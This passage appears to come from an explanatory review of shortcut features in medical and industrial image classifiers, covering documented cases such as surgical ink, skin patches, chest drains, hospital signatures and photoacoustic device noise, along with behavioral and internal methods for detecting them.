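# Finding shortcut features in medical and industrial image classifiers: internal inspection and behavioral testing

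## What a shortcut feature is and why ordinary accuracy does not reveal it

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label to a picture. The label might be "melanoma" or "benign" for a photograph of a mole, or "defective" for a photograph of a machine part. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled example images rather than following rules written by people. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, but it does not specify how the network should reach those answers. If dermatologists tend to draw on the skin around dangerous moles, the ink also predicts the label, and the network may learn to use the ink.

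A *shortcut feature* is a property of the image that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the condition the classifier should detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many separately described failures under the name "shortcut learning". An older name, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language.

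Auditors look for shortcut features through *behavioral testing*, in which they examine a model's outputs on chosen, altered or new images, and *internal inspection*, in which they examine what happens inside the network.

### Encoder, readout and the usual scores

A classifier can be divided into two parts. The *encoder* turns the image into a list of numbers, its *activations*, one for each neuron in a chosen layer. The *readout* turns the activations into a score and the score into a label. The investigator can choose any layer as the boundary. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) use this division in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. A shortcut can arise in either part. The encoder may never have learned to detect the disease, or it may detect both disease and ink while the readout gives the ink too much weight.

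The score usually runs from 0 to 1, and the developer sets a threshold above which the classifier labels an image "diseased". *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased images that the classifier labels diseased. *Specificity* is the share of healthy images that it labels healthy, and the *false-positive rate* is one minus the specificity. All three change with the threshold. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn diseased image scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that healthy images tend to score higher than diseased ones.

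Each of these figures is an average over the mix of images in the test set. *Worst-group accuracy* avoids this by grouping the images by both label and artifact, computing the accuracy in each group and reporting the lowest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto water or land backgrounds, usually matching the background to the bird. A standard network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The rarest combination, water birds on land, made up 56 of the 4,795 training images.

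### A worked example: ink on the skin

Suppose 80% of 500 melanomas and 10% of 500 benign lesions have ink marks, and a classifier has learned only the rule "ink means melanoma".

| Group | Images | The rule's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ink | 400 | melanoma | 100% |
| Melanoma, no ink | 100 | benign | 0% |
| Benign, ink | 50 | melanoma | 0% |
| Benign, no ink | 450 | benign | 100% |

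The rule classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly (85%), with a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85. These scores would look respectable, but the rule never examines the lesion, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. In a clinic where staff mark half the lesions of each class, accuracy drops to 50%. In a clinic where nobody uses ink, the rule calls every lesion benign. If 5% of the lesions there are melanomas, it is right 95% of the time and misses every cancer. The zeros in the table are the same in every clinic because they do not depend on how many images fall into each row.

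Training worked as intended here. In these data, the odds that a lesion is a melanoma are 400 to 50 if it is marked and 100 to 450 if it is not. Ink therefore multiplies the odds by 36, so a network that gives accurate probabilities for these images should use it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) attributes shortcut learning in general to this process, in which training fits the network's probabilities to the disease rate among images with the artifact and the rate among images without it.

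Kina and Petersen's own experiment is a real counterpart of the ink table. They trained a network to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on X-rays in which 75% of the diseased patients, but only 25% of the others, had a chest drain. The AUROC was 0.995 for distinguishing diseased patients with drains from healthy patients without them. It was 0.23 for distinguishing diseased patients without drains from healthy patients with them, so the network usually ranked the healthy patient higher. Without changing the network, Kina and Petersen then rescaled its scores separately for images with and without drains, as though the disease were equally common in both groups. Both AUROCs became 0.73. The encoder had evidently learned something about the lung that the readout had obscured. The test set had only 100 images, and the correction requires knowing whether each new patient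 has a drain.

### Why a random split keeps the shortcut

Developers normally shuffle their images, train on most of them and test on the rest. Shuffling spreads the ink evenly, so about 80% of the melanomas and 10% of the benign lesions in the test part will carry it, just as in the training part. On 200 held-out images, the ink rule's accuracy will usually be within a few percentage points of 85%. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the results, has the same problem. Keeping all of a patient's images on one side of the split doesn't help either, because the clinic's marking habit applies across patients.

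Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, tested models across 13 medical datasets, including X-rays, CT scans and heart tracings. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. The average AUROC was 0.87 on held-out data from the original source and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because patients and labelling practices also differ between hospitals.

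Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut features with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons appear in the other two corners. A classifier can therefore distinguish them equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. A simple network learned to use location. Testing it on more images from the same source would not reveal this, because all three rules give the same answers on those images, but testing it on images with stars in the moons' corners would.

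A model can even score higher on an ordinary test by using the shortcut. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, added artifacts such as a small text tag to a growing share of the diseased images in a training set. In chest X-rays, AUROC on test images from the same source rose with that share, but it fell on a reversed test, where the healthy patients' images had the artifact. CT scans showed a similar pattern, and the AUROC of one group of networks fell from 0.84 to 0.02 on the reversed test. A developer who picks the model with the best validation score may therefore pick the one that relies most on the artifact. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation data often contain the same correlation as the training data, and often have too few cases that would reveal the shortcut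 to guide the choice of model.

Even testing on data from another hospital may not reveal a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that both hospitals' data may contain the same one.

### Neighbouring terms

An *artifact* is something in an image that comes from taking, handling or labelling the image, such as ink, a ruler, burned-in text or scanner noise. It becomes a shortcut feature only if a model uses it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) makes the same distinction. It calls a correlation between the label and a feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to the task when solved as intended, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A model's *reliance* on a feature is how much its output would change if the feature changed and all else stayed the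 same.

Like a shortcut, *overfitting* can make a model do well in training and badly later. An overfitted model has memorized accidental details of individual training images, so it does badly on held-out images from the same source, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut still does well on them.

Steinmann and colleagues recommend using *confounder* in its strict causal sense, to mean a common cause of two things. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that identified which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and relied on the hospitals' different pneumonia rates to make its predictions. In this example, the hospital is the confounder and the token is the shortcut feature. Much of the machine-learning literature loosely calls the shortcut feature itself a "confounder".

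Here, *demographic bias* means that a model performs worse for some groups of patients. A shortcut is one possible cause. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, studied a skin classifier that missed acne more often in older patients. Its activations carried a lot of information about age, but a network can encode a property without using it. When the team trained versions that encoded age more or less strongly, the disparity did not change systematically, so an age shortcut probably did not cause it.

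Steinmann and colleagues also sort shortcuts by origin. *World-induced* correlations exist outside the dataset. For example, water birds live near water. *Sampling-induced* correlations come from how someone collected the images, for example if only the water bird pictures came from a photographer who signs them. Sampling-induced correlations can be deliberate. Attackers plant them to control a model, and researchers plant them to test an audit method against a known answer. Steinmann and colleagues then divide detection methods into four families, based on how easily a model learns the feature, altered inputs, explanations of the model's decisions, and causal analysis. They group remedies by whether they act on the data, on the model or at the time of use.

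### Cases that strain the definition

Some artifacts count as shortcut features even though they are, in a sense, evidence of the condition. For example, a dermatologist may circle a lesion in ink because it looks malignant. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions this risk for thick melanomas. The ink then reflects a trained doctor's sound judgment, but the classifier is supposed to assess the lesion itself. A model that relies on the ink gives the dermatologist no new information and cannot help a patient whom no one has examined yet. Pahde and colleagues class such markers as artifacts with medical meaning but no causal effect on the outcome.

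The chest drain is a harder case because doctors insert it to treat pneumothorax, so the correlation is neither a coincidence nor a quirk of one hospital. The drain is a shortcut if the classifier is meant to find patients who still need treatment, because it marks those who have already had it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports an overall AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, but 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. For a researcher searching an archive for past cases of pneumothorax, the drain would be good evidence. An audit therefore cannot determine whether a feature is a shortcut unless it specifies the classifier's task.

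The definition does not give a clear yes or no when the feature is patient sex. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a model that ignores sex may perform worse, but one that relies on it too heavily will miss the disease in men. Brown and colleagues treat the effect of such an attribute as the sum of a biological part, which may be useful, and a shortcut part. They call it shortcut learning when the attribute affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. This is workable, but the answer then depends partly on a value judgement about how many missed cases in the rarer group are acceptable in exchange for a gain elsewhere.

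### Localized and diffuse artifacts

A ruler or a text tag occupies one place in the image, so an auditor can crop it out, paint over it or check whether a heat map (a picture of how much each region contributed to the output) highlights it. A change in brightness or a scanner's characteristic noise is *diffuse*, meaning it covers the whole image, including the diseased area, so an auditor cannot isolate it in these ways.

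People may not see a shortcut feature either. Juodelyte and colleagues kept the noise they added too faint for the eye, and networks still used it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images where human experts could see no sign of it. Ong Ly and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of each image, which destroys every shape and leaves only the overall distribution of brightness. A network trained on shuffled chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection still reached an AUROC of 0.80. On shuffled images from another hospital, it reached only 0.53, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had not learned to detect the whitening of the lungs that pneumonia causes.

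The two kinds of shortcut may also surface at different depths of a network. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, planted both in training images and attached small classifiers to successive layers to see where the network became confident. Noise across the image took effect in earlier layers than small squares did. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary hospital X-rays. Confidence on images with drains rose late, as it had for the squares. But it also rose late on diseased images without drains, so signs of the disease could explain part of the rise. Confidence peaked early for scanner differences, as the theory predicts, but one scanner's images also had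 a letter "R" in the corner, which is a localized artifact, and that scanner contributed only four pneumothorax cases to the test set.

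## Documented cases in medical imaging

### Ink on the skin

The ink example in the previous section has a real counterpart. Dermatologists often outline a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a purple dye, before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether such marks would mislead a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin.

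The team photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink. They also cropped the images by hand to remove the ink. The network then scored all three sets.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Harmless moles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 of 107 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 of 107 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 of 107 |

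A difference between patients cannot explain the 41 extra false alarms, because each set contained the same lesions. Heat maps also linked the false alarms to the ink. This is strong evidence that the network relied on the ink, at least for harmless moles. An effect on melanomas would have been hard to detect, since the network already caught 22 of the 23 without ink.

The AUROC fell much less than the specificity because ink raised the scores of moles in general, but the melanomas still mostly ranked above them. This was partly because, in this design, either every lesion had ink or none did. In a clinic that marks only some lesions, marked moles would be ranked against unmarked melanomas, and the AUROC could fall further.

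Cropping is a less clean comparison. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than even the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove ink. It may have cut out other distractions or made the lesion larger in the frame. It is also uncertain why the classifier came to rely on ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training.

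### Coloured patches, band-aids and rulers

Ink caused false positives, but another artifact in skin images can make a network miss a cancer. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of skin images that many research groups use for training. Some of the images include a brightly coloured oval patch beside the lesion. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes the patches as colour calibration charts, while some other papers call them band-aids. The team retrieved 21,804 images, and the patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

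*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) misreports a result about these patches. It cites Nauta and colleagues for the claim that a network using the patch misses 68% of malignant cases when the patch is absent. The original experiment found nearly the opposite. The network missed about 11% of malignant lesions without a patch and 81% after the researchers pasted a patch into the same images. The nearest number to 68% in the original paper is 69.5%, the share of malignant images whose classification switched from malignant to benign when a patch was added.

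The 69.5% figure equals the drop in sensitivity across all the malignant images tested, from 88.6% to 19.1%. Nauta and colleagues describe it in one passage as a share of the malignant images that the network had initially classified correctly, but that share is about 78%.

The team took VGG16, a standard network already trained on other images, and retrained only its final classification layers on the ISIC data. They then removed patches from benign test images by *inpainting*, in which a second network fills a masked region with plausible skin. After this, the scores of 99.7% of these images moved towards "malignant", and 21.1% of the images crossed the threshold. Specificity on them fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. As a check, the team also inpainted random regions of images that had never had a patch. Those scores changed little, tending slightly towards "benign", so inpainting alone does not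 explain the result.

The team also cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded every image in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492. Inpainting the area where each patch had gone did not cause similar drops in the score, so the patch caused the drops, rather than the loss of whatever it covered.

The problem was hard to detect from the usual scores. Specificity on the full test set was 75.0%, but this combined 99.9% on benign images with patches and 53.7% on those without. A clinic that never uses such patches would see a specificity of around 53.7%. The patches don't explain the whole gap, because specificity on the patched benign images was still 78.8% after the patches were removed. Patches seem to occur more often beside lesions that are easy to recognize as harmless.

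Nauta and colleagues also trained a second network on images with every patch removed by inpainting, so it could not learn that patches go with benign lesions. Pasting a patch into malignant images still flipped 33.5% of them to "benign", and sensitivity fell from 83.9% to 51.2%. The researchers suggest that this network responded unpredictably to an object outside its training data. If so, the same effect probably explains some of the 69.5% of malignant images that flipped in the original network, and that figure overstates the effect of the learned correlation. The original network's reliance on patches is still well supported, because removing patches flipped 21.1% of benign images in that network and only 0.6% in the retrained one.

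Newer networks remain vulnerable. Le and colleagues trained five of them on ISIC images, including two vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and weigh the relations between them. They then added patches to 821 malignant test images. Average accuracy was between 83% and 86%, while worst-group accuracy ranged from 12% to 42%. This gap reflects both the effect of the patches and a general weakness at detecting cancer. ResNet-18, for example, recognized only 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one, a drop of 20 percentage points. Only about 12% of the training images were malignant.

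The evidence on rulers is thinner. Nauta and colleagues note that earlier work had found ruler markings more often beside malignant lesions. In a small number of outliers, the predicted probability of cancer dropped sharply when their random inpainting erased a ruler, but they did not test rulers systematically.

### Chest X-rays: the hospital, the data source and the treatment

The hospital that took an X-ray may leave traces all over the image, which are harder to point to than a patch or a ruler. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Their paper is the primary source for the metal token story in the previous section.

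Two of the three hospital systems had very different pneumonia rates. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Sorting the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia. A network trained on the pooled images reached 0.93 on new images from the same two systems but 0.82 on images from the third, in Indiana. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's more than 99.9% of the time.

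Those results made the hospital a plausible shortcut, but performance can drop on outside data for many reasons. To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets from the same two hospital systems that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When both had the same rate, the networks performed similarly on images from Indiana. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one as at the other, scores rose on data from the two training systems and fell on data from Indiana. Patients and equipment at the three sites had not changed, so this is good evidence that the unequal rates led the networks to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. It is less certain which image features identified the hospital. The best-known example is the metal token that technicians place in the field of view, but the evidence for it came from heat maps, and the researchers did not remove tokens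 to measure the effect.

COVID-19 detection was an extreme case of this problem. Developers needed training data quickly, and many took their COVID-19 images from one source and their comparison images from another, so anything that identified the source also identified the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained detectors on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The detectors appeared highly accurate on held-out images from the same sources but did much worse on images from new hospitals.

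To find the cause, the team made heat maps, which highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers also used generative networks to turn COVID-19 images into plausible negatives and vice versa, which revealed other differences that a detector could exploit. Finally, they edited images by swapping features such as the side markers, and the detectors' outputs changed. This showed that the detectors used the edited features, but it could not account for every cue in the data. Ong Ly and colleagues' later test with shuffled pixels, described in the previous section, suggests that overall brightness was another cue in a public COVID-19 collection. Text in an image can also mislead newer pre-trained models such as PubMedCLIP (see the next section).

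Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist review the pneumothorax cases in a public test set and record which patients had a chest drain. About 80% did, so the overall AUROC mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. Because the original labels did not record drains, the overall figure hid how much worse the classifier ranked patients without them.

This subgroup result shows that the network performed worse on untreated patients, which is the clinically urgent finding, but it doesn't show that the drain was the reason. Patients with and without drains may also differ in how much air has collected, how ill they are and how staff took the X-ray. Kina and Petersen's experiment adds support for the drain explanation, because their network usually ranked healthy patients with drains above diseased patients without them. A network that ignored drains and everything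 associated with them would not be expected to do this. But these were different networks, and Kina and Petersen had chosen the imbalance in the training data. A 2026 experiment also examined chest drains, using sparse features, a form of internal inspection.

### Brain scans and the outline left by software

Some suspected shortcuts come from processing steps meant to make images easier to analyse. Before training a network on brain MRI scans, researchers often use software to remove everything outside the brain, a step called *skull-stripping*. This leaves a sharp artificial edge where the software placed the brain's boundary.

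Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, studied the effect of this step in scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a widely used research collection. They selected 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They kept all of a person's scans in the same part of the data split. They prepared each scan with and without the skull, then made *binarized* versions, in which every point is black or white depending on a brightness threshold. Binarization removes the fine contrast between the brain's gray and white matter and leaves only shapes.

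The three thresholds and the original brightness, each with and without the skull, gave eight kinds of input. For each, the team did 30 training runs with different data splits and starting values, and excluded runs that failed to converge. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The average accuracies were as follows, with thresholds given as a share of the typical brightness of white matter.

| Binarization threshold | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
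|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

The most striking result is the 78.1% accuracy on skull-stripped scans at the lowest threshold. These scans keep most of the tissue inside the brain mask, so they resemble silhouettes. A network could evidently come close to the best accuracy using the size and shape of the brain. Heat maps supported this, with much of the relevance along the edge of the tissue. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the ADNI data contained a Clever Hans effect, partly introduced by skull-stripping.

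The experiment does not establish that conclusion. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use the loss of volume as a sign of it. A network that measures shrinkage is using evidence of the disease, even if it ignores other evidence researchers hoped it would find. The outline would be a shortcut feature if the skull-stripping software made different errors on patients' and healthy people's scans, and the network used those errors to tell the groups apart. The outline might instead just make real shrinkage easier to detect. The 10-point gain from skull-stripping is consistent with either explanation.

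The design also leaves open whether a network trained on ordinary scans ignores gray-white contrast. The team trained a separate network for each kind of input, so the similar accuracies show only that a network can do without that contrast. The heat maps only partly help to settle the question, because the regions that carried the top 40% of the relevance in the ordinary skull-stripped scans overlapped with those in the binarized scans by only 24% to 31% of their combined volume. A more direct test would be to alter the edge of the brain mask in the scans given to one trained network, leave the tissue unchanged, and measure how the output changes.

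### Signatures of a laboratory or a device

Laboratories differ in how they slice, stain and scan tissue. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*, studied the effect of these differences using slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection to which many hospitals contributed. Networks could easily identify which site had submitted a slide, even after the standard methods of colour normalisation were applied.

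Patients' survival, genetic mutations, tumour stage and ethnicity also varied between the sites that supplied the slides, so a network could predict these partly by recognizing the site. Howard and colleagues found that accuracy estimates were too optimistic when slides from the same site appeared in both training and test data. They proposed putting all of a site's slides in one set or the other, while balancing the outcomes as far as possible. The evidence that networks rely on the site is indirect. A network may do worse on a new site because it can no longer use the shortcut, or because what it learned about tissue does not transfer to unfamiliar stains.

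Even machines of the same make and model can leave different signatures in their images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound waves that tissue produces as it absorbs the light, letting researchers map blood and its oxygen content. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four devices of one model. The devices differed in electronic noise and laser energy at each wavelength, among other things. One had several broken sensors and produced ring-shaped noise. In another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early, which caused streaks across the image.

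The team corrected the images of patients from two of these devices as well as they could. They interpolated the broken sensors, realigned the early ones, reduced the noise and matched the depth of the skin. Statistical dependence between image and device, where zero means none, fell from 0.440 to 0.189, while dependence between image and disease barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.043. By this measure, the images were still more strongly linked to the device than to the disease.

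A network trained to identify the device from the corrected images reached an AUROC of 1.0. The researchers then gave networks progressively smaller pieces of the image. With a square of tissue 3 millimetres across, about 1% of the original area, the AUROC was still 0.98 when the network received all the wavelengths and 0.74 when it received only one. Cropping, which had worked well against ink, therefore does not fix an artifact like this.

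None of that shows that a disease classifier would use the device. To test this, Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, and varied how strongly the disease was correlated with one device in the training data. They measured this correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when device and disease are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one fully determines the other. If devices and diagnoses are evenly split, a phi of 0.5 in either direction means that 75% of the patients on one device and 25% of those on the other have the disease, the same imbalance that Kina and Petersen used for chest drains.

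At that level, the network did well only on test data with a similar or stronger correlation, and its AUROC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and reversed. It tended to call patients on one device diseased and patients on the other healthy. When device and disease coincided completely in training, its predictions depended entirely on the device. Without a correlation, heat maps centred on the tissue where a doctor would expect signs of disease. As the correlation grew, they moved to areas above the skin and at the edges, and finally to an arc that matched the ring-shaped noise.

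Networks trained without the correlation had no notable gap between devices, although the device was just as easy to identify from the images. The researchers created the correlations by choosing which patients to include, so the study shows what would happen in a badly balanced trial, not a fault in a particular product.

### The cases by artifact and route of discovery

| Case | Kind of artifact | How it came to light | Reliance |
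|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ink (Winkler and colleagues) | Localized; drawn on the patient | Input alteration, with heat maps in support | Shown on the same lesions |
| Coloured patches (Nauta and colleagues; Le and colleagues) | Localized; placed beside the lesion | Input alteration | Shown, though insertion probably overstates it |
| Rulers (Nauta and colleagues) | Localized; placed beside the lesion | By-product of input alteration | Suggested by a few images |
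| Hospital in pneumonia X-rays (Zech and colleagues) | Mixed; token and general image traits | External data, then altered training sets | Shown for the hospital, inferred for the token |
| Source of COVID-19 X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | Mixed; lettering and general image traits | External data and heat maps, then input alteration | Shown for the edited features |
| Chest drains (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | Localized; part of the treatment | Subgroup analysis | Inferred, with later support from Kina and Petersen |
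| Brain outline (Tinauer and colleagues) | Localized; left by software | Networks retrained on altered scans, and heat maps | Inferred; may not be a shortcut |
| Laboratory in histology slides (Howard and colleagues) | Diffuse; staining and scanning | Site prediction, then testing on separate sites | Inferred |
| Photoacoustic device (Bender and colleagues) | Diffuse; noise and sensor faults | Device prediction, then altered training sets and subgroup analysis | Shown for correlations that the researchers created |

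The type of artifact largely determined which experiment was possible. Researchers could add ink or paste a patch into an image and see a trained network's output change. Nobody has an equally simple way to make a slide look as if another laboratory stained it, or to give a scan the noise of another machine, without altering the rest of the image. In the pneumonia and photoacoustic studies, the researchers instead varied the training data and compared the resulting networks. This method can reveal a cause just as well, but it requires access to the training process, which outside auditors of a finished product seldom have.

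Researchers found none of these cases by inspecting neurons or other internal components. Le and colleagues searched their networks for neurons that responded to the coloured patches, but the patches were already a known problem, and the method needed an outline of each one. Prior knowledge also guided most of the behavioral tests. Researchers tested ink because dermatologists use it, and they counted drains because a radiologist recognized what a drain implies. The list therefore probably overrepresents artifacts that a specialist can see and name.

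## Documented cases in industrial inspection and in pre-trained models

### Learning from normal parts

A hospital archive may hold thousands of images of a disease, but a well-run factory makes few defective parts. *ESRPCB* (2025), a paper on inspecting printed circuit boards, cites the low defect rate as a reason developers struggle to collect enough examples. New defects may also look unlike earlier ones.

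Many industrial systems therefore use *anomaly detection*. The system learns only from images of normal parts and gives each new image an *anomaly score*, which measures how much it differs from them. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the part. Strictly speaking, such a system cannot learn a shortcut feature, because its training images include no defects for an artifact to predict. It can still respond to changes unrelated to defects, such as a new lamp, so its results also depend on the camera, the lighting and the software that shrinks the images. *From Lab to Factory* (Hönel and Nordqvist, 2025) offers practitioners ways to spot this fragility in detectors that work with low-quality factory images.

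Other industrial systems are ordinary classifiers trained on labelled faults, and these can learn shortcuts in the same way as medical ones.

### ID tags on power-line insulators

In *Automated processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence outputs in deep learning models*, Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers of this second kind. They used drone photographs of power-line insulators, which are stacks of shells. The classifiers labeled images of single shells as healthy, broken or "flashover", meaning damaged by an electric arc across the surface. The public dataset had 13,336 healthy shells, 2,564 with flashover damage and 1,204 broken ones. They trained two small networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3 Small, and each classified about 91% of the test images correctly.

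The researchers wanted to find errors and shortcuts without having a person study every heat map. They made a heat map for each image with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that raised the score of the predicted class. They then trained an anomaly detector on the heat maps instead of the photographs. The detector turns each heat map into a point in a ten-dimensional space. Training pulls the points for correctly classified images towards a centre and pushes those for misclassified images away. A maintenance operator reviews any new image whose heat map lands too far from the centre.

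In one published example, EfficientNet-B0 correctly classified a shell with flashover damage. Glare almost hid the damage, and the heat map highlighted an ID tag printed on the shell. Floreale and colleagues present this as a shortcut that their method identified, but the evidence is weak. They did not remove the tag to see whether the output changed. They also did not report how often tags appear on damaged and healthy shells, so the tag may not predict flashover damage at all.

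The method would probably not have sent this image to an operator either. In its test batch, the threshold was a distance of 1.9 from the centre, and the network had misclassified every image farther away than 1.1. It classified the tagged shell correctly, so the shell must have been within 1.1 of the centre, well inside the threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught more images, but it flagged ten correctly classified images along with ten misclassified ones.

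The team compared their method with the *faithfulness metric*, which hides random parts of an image and tests whether the output changes most when the heat map rates the hidden parts as important. If not, the metric flags the image. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of images that operators had to review.

| Network and predicted fault | Gain, heat-map detector | Reviewed | Gain, faithfulness metric | Reviewed |
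|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, flashover | 8.5 | 19% | 9.2 | 12% |
| EfficientNet-B0, broken | 6.4 | 11% | 12.9 | 45% |
| MobileNetV3, flashover | 9.9 | 15% | 26.2 | 92% |
| MobileNetV3, broken | 7.3 | 15% | 12.1 | 32% |
| Average | 8.0 | 15% | 15.1 | 45% |

The 8% gain and 15% review rate in the paper's abstract are averages for the heat-map detector and cover only images that the network had already labelled as faulty. Damaged shells that the network labelled as healthy were never screened, and EfficientNet-B0 failed to recognize about a quarter of the shells with flashover damage. Achieving the gains would also require operators to correct every mistake they are shown.

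Under that assumption, reviewing more images can only help, so the faithfulness metric's larger gains are not a fair sign of quality. The share of flagged images that were really misclassified, called the *precision*, is more informative. On average, it was 57% for the heat-map detector and 32% for the faithfulness metric. Floreale and colleagues prefer the *F1 score*, which is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of all errors that the method caught, so it is low if either is low. Their method had the higher F1 score in all four comparisons, but the smallest lead was 0.37 to 0.35, and scores typically varied by about 0.2 or more between test batches.

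### An anomaly detector that got worse with better images

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger industrial experiment. Unsupervised learning is training without labels for the task, and it covers both anomaly detectors and many of the large pre-trained encoders that developers reuse. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

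For the industrial half, the team used MVTec-AD, a public set of images of 15 kinds of products and materials. They built a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which compares a new image, pixel by pixel, with every normal image in the training set. If x is the new image and u₁ to u_N are the normal ones, the anomaly score is

s(x) = −(1/γ) ln [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²) ]

Here ‖x − uⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two images' pixel values. The exponential gives the most weight to the training images closest to x, so the score is a softened version of the distance to the nearest normal image. The constant γ controls how soft it is.

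Heat maps showed that the score came mostly from pixels in the real defect, but some of it came from the background. To find out why, the researchers also split the score by frequency. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as grain or noise. A standard operation, the discrete cosine transform, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, one for each frequency. These patterns don't overlap mathematically, so the squared distance splits neatly into a separate part for each:

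‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − u))²

The team inserted this transform and its inverse in front of the detector. The two cancel out, so the score stays the same, but relevance propagation, which traces a score back towards the input, can then divide the score among both pixels and frequencies. The real defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. Much of the irrelevant share of the score came from high-frequency detail, including wood grain, specks on pills and individual toothbrush bristles.

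To test this, the team changed how the test images were shrunk to the detector's input size of 224 by 224 pixels, without changing the trained detector. They had first used a crude method that keeps some of the original pixels and discards the rest, which leaves a lot of high-frequency noise. They then switched to a better method that smooths the image as it shrinks it, to simulate a software change after deployment. The average F1 score for finding defects fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%.

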